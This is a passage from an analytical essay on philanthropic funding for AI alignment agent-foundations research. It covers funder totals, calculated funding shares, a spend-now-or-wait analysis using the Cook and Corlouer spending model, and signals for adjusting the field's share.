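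MIRI did not shrink when it changed direction. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025, much of it to build up communications and technical governance teams. Its theorists had to find funding elsewhere, and the available sources have changed a great deal since.

| Funder | Total giving | Known links to agent theory |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in 2025, about $1 billion expected in 2026 | Among the funders of Kosoy's agenda |
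| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, $64 million in 2026 | $165,000 to a field network in 2025; also among the funders of Kosoy's agenda |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6 million a year until 2024, $1.2 million in 2025 | Closed in August 2026; its successor expects to give $4 million this year |
| Alignment Project, UK AI Security Institute | Pooled fund of over £27 million | Learning theory, which counts only under the broad definition |
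| ARIA, a UK research agency | About $74 million in itemised grants | Among the funders of Kosoy's agenda; also pays for formal safety guarantees |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million in its first round | A small fund for corrigibility research |

Coefficient Giving matters most because it accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, reported that Coefficient had judged most agent foundations work to be below its funding bar. If Coefficient still gives theory almost nothing, the other funders would have to give theory nearly 9% of their money for theory to get 4% of the total.

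Their grants so far are much smaller than that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, about 0.5% of that year's total. Manifund also reports that the fund withdrew a 2026 grant recommendation for Wentworth in October, after he made public statements that it called contrary to its values. He had already received an earlier, faster grant. The field has twenty people and few funders, so one such decision can affect a whole line of research.

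The UK money is the largest new source, but most of it supports other kinds of theory. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes what a model does in new situations, which is a question about neural networks. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon for 2021–2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). The laboratory studies decision theory and game theory, but its aim is cooperation between AI systems.

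A single large grant could make these estimates obsolete. Coefficient has committed $10 million to an institute that Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If the institute spent 40% of that on agent theory, it would be spending as much as the core field costs in a year.

### Against the calculated shares

The core field has about 2% of the people, which is below all four shares from the worked example. The next table shows what each share would mean in a field of 730 technical staff.

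| Calculated share | Assumptions | Theorists | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | One in ten chance of working, leverage-adjusted | 29 | $1.8 million |
| 8% | One in ten chance, decision importance | 58 | $7.6 million |
| 16% | Even chance, leverage-adjusted | 117 | $19 million |
| 30% | Even chance, decision importance | 219 | $40 million |

If the right share is 4%, the next dollar for theory does about twice as much good as the next dollar for near-term work, and if it is 16%, about nine times as much.

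Under the formula, theory's present 2% share is correct for someone who thinks it has about a 2% chance of working, or about a 5% chance after the leverage adjustment. That is close to the view of MIRI's leaders. An outsider who puts the chance at 10% should want the share to at least double. Theory's share of the money is perhaps 0.4%, which implies a chance of about 1% or less, and few people who have looked at the field are that pessimistic.

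The broad definition weakens this conclusion, because theory in that sense already has between 3% and 7% of the staff, which is within the range that a one in ten chance supports. But a funder who uses the broad count also has to consider how useful neighbouring theory would be if AI arrives late. Proofs about how neural networks learn may be of little use if AI also arrives in another form.

### Is the field betting on early arrival?

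In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says people who work on AI safety are already hedging strongly against early AI and may even have begun to bet on it. He is not sure, because nobody can see the whole portfolio of work. He thinks the community probably undervalues work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as foundational research. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* says instead that the present distribution of effort may be about right.

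The history of agent theory fits Ord's suspicion. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) lists 323 events, such as new organisations, papers and grants. Its foundations and strategy category makes up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. Agent theory has almost no events after 2021 except MIRI's change of direction. The percentages exaggerate the decline because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly. The category also includes forecasting and grand strategy.

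The spending figures are evidence against Ord's view. The same data set has about $764 million in itemised grants, of which $326 million went to field-building, such as training programmes and fellowships. That is the largest category, and much of it produces results slowly. So the portfolio as a whole could be reasonably balanced between short and long timelines while theory, one of its slowest parts, still gets too little. Ord and Multiplier disagree about the whole portfolio, so theory's 2% share is weak evidence for either side.

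### What limits growth

Even the largest calculated share would add $40 million a year, about 2% of what funders expect to give in 2026. The total amount of money is therefore not what limits the field, though individual theorists can run out of funding. Funding has been hardest to get for groups that Coefficient would not support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* estimated that these groups could together reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In one grant round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, which its managers attributed partly to friction over grants to individuals, made things worse for people without an employer.

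Judging the work is a bigger difficulty. The theorist Alex Altair explains in *Agent foundations* that researchers in his field run no experiments, because what they study does not depend on any particular physical system, and that they have not yet settled which mathematical objects to study. A grant-maker therefore has neither test results nor an agreed set of theorems to judge by. Kidd dealt with this by leaving the choice to PIBBSS.

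The available judges have drawbacks too. Lightcone Commons, a grants platform that started in July 2026, has fifteen part-time evaluators. They include Yudkowsky, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, so at least three have worked on the subject. But Yudkowsky and Soares led MIRI when it gave up on the work. Active theorists would also know the subject, but they would be judging their friends and rivals.

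Grant processes can lower this barrier by letting one person approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, so a theorist has to persuade only one of them. Opinions of the same applicant can differ widely. In the fund's 2025 grant to the field network, one group of recommenders put in $97,000, another $43,000 and a third nothing, though the groups also had different priorities.

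The number of trained researchers becomes the limit if theory grows a lot. If each of the twenty theorists can train one newcomer every two years, and the newcomers can then train others, the field would reach 29 people in about a year and 117 in about five. If funders put up $19 million at once, they would mostly attract the mediocre research that Cotton-Barratt warned about. These figures are guesses, and a few good mathematicians who changed fields could speed up the growth.

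There is a little evidence on how many good proposals are waiting for funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The fund may have been too small, or most of the proposals may have been weak. An outside expert could find out which in a few weeks by reading the rejected applications, and the answer would be more informative than another forecast of when AI will arrive.

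### What one more grant would buy

The next $200,000 grant would fund one theorist for a year. Abram Demski is the clearest example of a theorist it could support. In *Understanding Trust project update*, he reports that he has funding for 2025 and 2026 and is asking for donations for 2027. In 2025 he published a paper on trust between agents. His earlier paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects were guaranteed, while the new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. This is closer to the situation of a real AI system, though Demski calls the improvement incremental.

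The effect of a grant depends on what would happen without it. Demski says his savings would last beyond the years his grants cover, so money for 2027 might pay for a later year of work rather than determine whether he works in 2027. For a newcomer with no savings, the same money could determine whether they enter the field. Because the field has so few people, the newcomer may be the better choice if an experienced theorist has time to supervise them.

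Smaller sums are also useful. The Corrigibility Research Fund has made eight grants averaging $16,500 and paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. A completed argument is easier to assess than a plan, but prizes only help people who can afford to work before they are paid.

A group of eight would cost about $1.6 million a year, which is within the range of Coefficient's current call for founders of new safety organisations. It would raise the number of core theorists by 40% and bring the field almost to the lowest of the calculated shares. It would also be large enough to work as a team, going by Kenna and Berche's figures for mathematics and philosophy. The hard part would be finding eight suitable people from outside the present twenty, since hiring existing theorists would not enlarge the field.

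## Deciding whether to fund the theory now or wait

A funder could accept every estimate so far and still decide to wait, because the theory matters mostly if AI arrives late, and in that case there will be time to start later. This argument holds only if a funder who waits can still buy the same research.

### The case for waiting

A funder can learn more about AI timelines simply by waiting. In the weighted average of the five forecasts, transformative AI has a 43% chance of arriving after 2036. That chance rises to 54% (43/79) if it has not arrived by the end of 2028, and to 78% if it has not arrived by the end of 2032.

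A short delay also lowers the chance of finishing in time only slightly. A ten-year theory project that starts in January 2027 has a 43% chance of being ready before AI arrives. Under the earlier guess of 20% for 2056, the chance that AI still has not arrived falls by just under 4% a year after 2036, so starting two years later lowers the project's chance to about 40%. In exchange, the funder spends nothing in the 21% of cases where AI arrives before 2029. Dividing 40% by the 79% chance that the project goes ahead gives about a 50% chance of finishing in time per project budget spent, compared with 43% for starting now. That overstates the gain, because funders pay researchers year by year and could stop when AI arrived, so starting now risks at most two years' pay in those cases rather than ten.

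Delaney argues that people can switch from short-range to long-range plans more easily than the reverse. This also supports waiting, at least for work that does not have to be done in sequence over many years.

Waiting might also make theory much cheaper. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. By then, AI workers could replace scarce human workers, and money invested today might have grown 10 to 100 times. They suggest using AI researchers to speed up neglected armchair fields such as population ethics, and agent theory fits that description well.

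MacAskill thinks the case is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that the whole argument fails if giving money well depends on learning from the real world step by step, which no amount of AI labour can speed up.

Carol N (2026), writing for Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argued that a large donor should give 30–50% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, where MacAskill's draft suggested 5%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as anyone's, and a donor who waits will supply a smaller share of a much larger pool. New organisations also need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. MacAskill would still spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities now. Eight theorists would cost $1.6 million a year, so both sides could fund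 them despite their disagreement.

A funder who waits should hold the money for theory in something other than AI shares. The shares do best if AI arrives soon, when the theory is worth least. If AI is late because investment collapsed, the shares lose value just when the theory becomes more valuable.

Waiting won't bring certainty either. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people will probably remain unsure until the events are about to happen, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

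### Work that has to happen in order

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work are worth more early and which late. One reason to wait is that people see distant problems badly, so a researcher who starts decades ahead may work on the wrong risk, or on part of a risk that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

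Four other effects favour an early start:

- A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- A skill learned early is useful for longer.
- Effort spent on recruiting people or raising money can grow. He thought one early hour of building a movement could well yield a hundred hours later.
- Some work has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

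He concluded that people should set direction and grow the field early, and leave most direct work on particular risks until later. Work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early rather than late.

When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the top AI researchers among them gave 2050. He had 25 to 35 years in mind. The median of the combined forecast is now 2034, eight years away, so by his reasoning the time for direct work is much closer. He also allowed for some early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or help with fundraising.

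Agent theory includes work on both sides of Ord's division. Writing proofs is direct work that AI systems will increasingly be able to do. Finding out which definitions fail is closer to setting direction, because every later proof depends on the definitions. Training theorists counts as growth. Ord's advice therefore supports funding work on definitions and training now, and waiting to fund large teams that prove theorems.

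The steps in agent theory do seem to come in order. Someone has to define trust before anyone can prove that it carries over from one AI system to its successor, and the proof has to exist before anyone can turn it into a training method. Wentworth's original plan was also sequential, with three years for concepts followed by five for practice. Ord was least sure about this effect, though, because the business examples he knew suggested that sequential work needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

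Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that people should do more direct work early than Ord had suggested, partly because a later catastrophe might make long-term preparation useless.

A more extreme version of Ord's view appears in the comments on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post with a simple model of when to spend. The post's author tried treating labour like money, with 1% of the necessary labour available at the start, a 20% return on building capacity and a median AGI date of 2050. In this model, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The author was unsure whether this modelled labour correctly. The calculation also assumes that new recruits can do any amount of research at once, which is impossible when the work is sequential.

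### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer built the most detailed model of this choice in 2022. They imagined a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

The model follows three stocks. M is money, R is research and I is influence, and a prime marks how fast each one changes. With Cook's own guesses for most of the constants, the equations are

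M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x_R and x_I are the yearly spending on research and influence, and r is the return on savings. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 give diminishing returns, so doubling research spending in a year raises that year's new research by only about 23%. The last terms are the yearly losses of research and influence described earlier. The factor c falls over time because more people compete to influence AI companies.

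Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which each can partly replace the other. The chance that things go well if AGI arrives at time t is then a logistic curve,

Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. (Their technical section leaves out the division, which would make the probability greater than 1, but a simplified version of the model includes it.)

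The funder does not know when AGI will arrive, so the last step averages over the dates:

chance of success = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

For each date, the formula multiplies the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then by the chance of success if it does. It discounts later dates by d, set at 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that might come first. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes the total across all dates.

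The table gives the best average yearly spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

Funders were spending at most about 3% a year at the time, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should probably spend more. The benefit of following the best schedule depends heavily on timelines and difficulty. With a median AI arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule was about 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. With a median of 2050 and a hard problem, it was only about 1.6% better. Someone funding agent theory in case AI arrives late is closer to the second case, where the exact schedule hardly matters.

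The high rates also depend on treating guesses as known values. Cook later gave nearly every input a range and looked for one rate that did well across those ranges. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best simple schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary. The post with the simpler model found a peak of 3% a year for a median timeline of 2050, and 5% for a median only ten years away.

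#### When to bet on late arrival

Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AGI soon should save for a late one in only a few cases. In those cases, the chance of success was low but would rise steeply once preparedness reached a level attainable within a few decades. The discount rate was also low, and influence either stayed affordable or did not matter much. In their example, the median AGI date was 2030, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately was 0.1%, and the discount rate was 0.5%.

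Anyone who thinks alignment needs a deep theory believes roughly that the problem is very hard, that near-term methods barely help, and that a finished theory would greatly improve the odds. But a late bet in the model means saving money, and it includes no research that takes ten years to finish, so the model does not show that such a person should fund theorists today.

The exponent of 0.3 is more informative on that question. If one unit is the research that $1 million buys in one year, spending $1 million a year for ten years produces ten units, or about 8.6 after some of it has gone out of date. Spending the same $10 million in a single year produces 10^0.3, or about 2 units. If the $10 million first grows a hundredfold, the top of MacAskill's range, spending the resulting $1 billion in a year produces 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9 units, which is still slightly less than steady spending produces.

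With an exponent of 0.6, the top of Cook's range, the billion dollars would produce 63 units, and waiting would be clearly better. MacAskill and his critics disagree mainly about this number. The exponent is high if AI researchers can split theory into thousands of parallel tasks, and low if they have to wait for one good definition before anyone can take the next step.

Cook's guess for a last-minute effort was far lower. He set the exponent at 0.05 for research done after a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI was about six months away. At that value, a billion dollars buys only 1.4 times as much research as a million. He expected a few highly skilled people to do most of the useful work in that period, and thought they would achieve more if they had earlier research to build on. Nesov makes the same point about AI researchers.

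#### What the model leaves out

Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest omission from their model was research by people outside the funder's control, especially for anyone who expects AI to arrive late. The omission is harmless if outsiders do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. Few outsiders work on agent theory now, though AI systems could do much of this outside research within a few years. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so it doesn't apply to a funder who hopes to pay for a successful campaign for a pause.

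In a second version of the model, people build up their skills and then "crunch", using them for immediate work. The crunch peaked after the most likely date for AGI, and one reader asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. The peak comes late because the community's capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI declines. Another commenter thought a 2% discount rate was far too high for risks unrelated to AI.

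The inputs are also out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had $32 billion, more than half of it belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks. They counted about $4 billion of this as money for AI risk. Their middle column uses a median of 2040, which was then 18 years away. Today's combined median of 2034 is eight years away, as the first column's median of 2030 was for them, so that column is the closest match.

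### What it is worth to know the date

If the main reason to wait is to learn about timelines, the value of waiting depends on how much a better forecast would improve spending. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated this with the same model, using a short forecast (median 2027) and a medium one (median 2039). A funder who switched from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changed the schedule to match, would gain 40% in expected success. A funder who switched the other way would gain 20%.

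These large gains came from large changes of mind, and small changes were worth very little, particularly for funders who started near even odds. A funder who already uses a broad mixture of forecasts is in that position, and probably would not gain much by delaying theory funding for two years to refine the mixture.

### Keeping a core team

The cheapest way to wait is to fund a small group to continue research in the field, and to expand the group if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. A worked comparison shows how much this option is worth.

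Suppose agent theory closes and a funder revives it later. It might take a year to find suitable people, and they would then spend the three years on bad ideas that Wentworth thought his training programme saved newcomers. A theory that would have been ready in January 2037 is now ready in January 2041. Kokotajlo's March distribution gave AI a 24% chance of arriving after January 2037. Assume that in each later year there is an 8% chance that AI arrives, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that the delayed theory is still in time is

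0.24 × 0.92⁴ = 0.17.

Closing the field therefore loses about 7 points of in-time probability.

The result does not depend much on this forecast, because a later forecast makes the theory more likely to be ready in time but makes each year of delay matter less. Kokotajlo's interval ran past 2050, which suggests a yearly chance nearer 6% and a loss of about 5 points. The weighted average gives a 43% chance of arrival after 2036 but a yearly rate of just under 4%, so the loss is about 6 points. Lifland and colleagues' figures, with the 8% rate, give a loss of 3 points.

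If the theory has a one in ten chance of working, the 7 points become 0.7. The theory improves the outcome only where near-term methods fail, which happens in 22% of late arrivals in the earlier example. That leaves about 0.15 points of added success.

A core team of eight would cost $16 million up to January 2037, and less if AI arrived first. Technical safety work as a whole receives about $1 billion a year. If each of those dollars did as much good as a dollar spent on the team, one year's spending would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 9 percentage points, and ten years' spending would raise it by more than 90. An additional dollar spent on near-term work almost certainly does less good than a dollar spent on the team, so funding the team is the better use of money.

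If the theory has a 2% chance of working, which is close to what MIRI's leaders seem to believe, the equivalent figure for near-term work is just under 2 points a year. Near-term work might match that, in which case there is no strong reason to keep the team.

The calculation favours the team by assuming the field would otherwise be ready by 2037. The earlier spread of lags gave only a 45% chance of that, even if the theory can work, and including this lowers the 9 points to about 4. Someone would also have to pay for the later expansion. However, the calculation also leaves out everything the team discovers while it waits, which would count in the team's favour.

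The comparison also applies only to funding that determines whether the field survives. About twenty people work on agent theory now, and they have several funders, so the field would survive if one left. A funder should find out who else is paying before crediting its grant with the full 7 points.

A core team meant to preserve expertise should have different duties from an ordinary research group. Its members should take on students, record failed approaches and test whether outsiders can follow what they write. If eight theorists work alone on private problems and then retire, the next funder will still need the four years to rebuild that expertise.

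### Signals for raising or lowering the share

A funder who keeps a core team also needs to decide in advance what would make the team grow or shrink. The table uses the earlier formula and usefulness figures, the weighted average of the arrival forecasts, and a one in ten chance that the theory can work. On those assumptions, theory should get 8% of alignment money. The changes to the forecast are illustrative.

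| What happens | Assumed effect on the forecast | New share |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows sharply for a year | Arrival before 2029 becomes a quarter as likely, and arrival in 2029–2032 half as likely, before rescaling | 11% |
| AI progress keeps its present pace | Lifland and colleagues' forecast proves right | 3% |
| A binding limit on training holds for four years | Every date moves four years later | 11% |
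| A binding limit holds for eight years | Every date moves eight years later | 16% |
| AI investment collapses | Even odds of a four-year delay | 9% |
| AI produces good new concepts | Half the probability falls before 2029, and the chance that theory works rises to 30% | 9% |

METR's doubling time is the obvious measure of the pace of progress. If it rose from 3.6 months to a year and stayed there for a year, that would be a clear signal, but one disappointing model would not be. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how expert opinion has already swung back and forth within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI later, and by the time he published it their views were moving back toward earlier dates.

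A limit on training should raise the share only if it binds companies and someone can check that they obey it. Most of the pause proposals would not yet meet those conditions, so they should change the share little or not at all until one has delayed a model.

A fall in share prices is weak evidence of an investment collapse. Cancelled data centres and smaller training runs are much better evidence, because they affect when AI arrives. A collapse would raise theory's share of the funder's budget only from 8% to 9%, because companies might recover quickly or find cheaper methods. But it would also reduce many donors' wealth, so a funder should protect the core team's budget in dollars, even if its percentage then rises.

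Good new concepts from AI would make the theory more likely to succeed, but they would also suggest that transformative AI was close, which would make a hedge against long timelines less valuable. These effects nearly cancel in the table. However, less of the money should go to theorists who work unaided, and more to computing power and to people who can judge what the AI proposes.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that AI had not yet shown it could produce rare creative ideas. He was impressed that an AI had disproved a conjecture of Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics not known to be related. But he distinguished this from inventing a new theory, as Claude Shannon did when he made it possible to ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. A practical test for agent theory would be whether an AI system can produce a definition that independent theorists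 still use a year later, such as a definition of what would have happened if the program had taken the $10.

At the training rate assumed earlier, the field would take about two and a half years to grow from 20 people to the 58 that an 8% share implies. A funder can cut the field in a single grant round, but reversing the cut might take four years. So it makes sense to act early on encouraging signals, perhaps by moving halfway to the new share, and to wait until a discouraging signal has lasted a year or more before cutting.

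Even the most discouraging row does not justify a cut now. Three per cent of 730 technical safety staff is 22 people, about as many as work on the theory today. If the funder also applies the full adjustment for leverage, the share falls to just over 1%, or about nine people, roughly the size of the core team.
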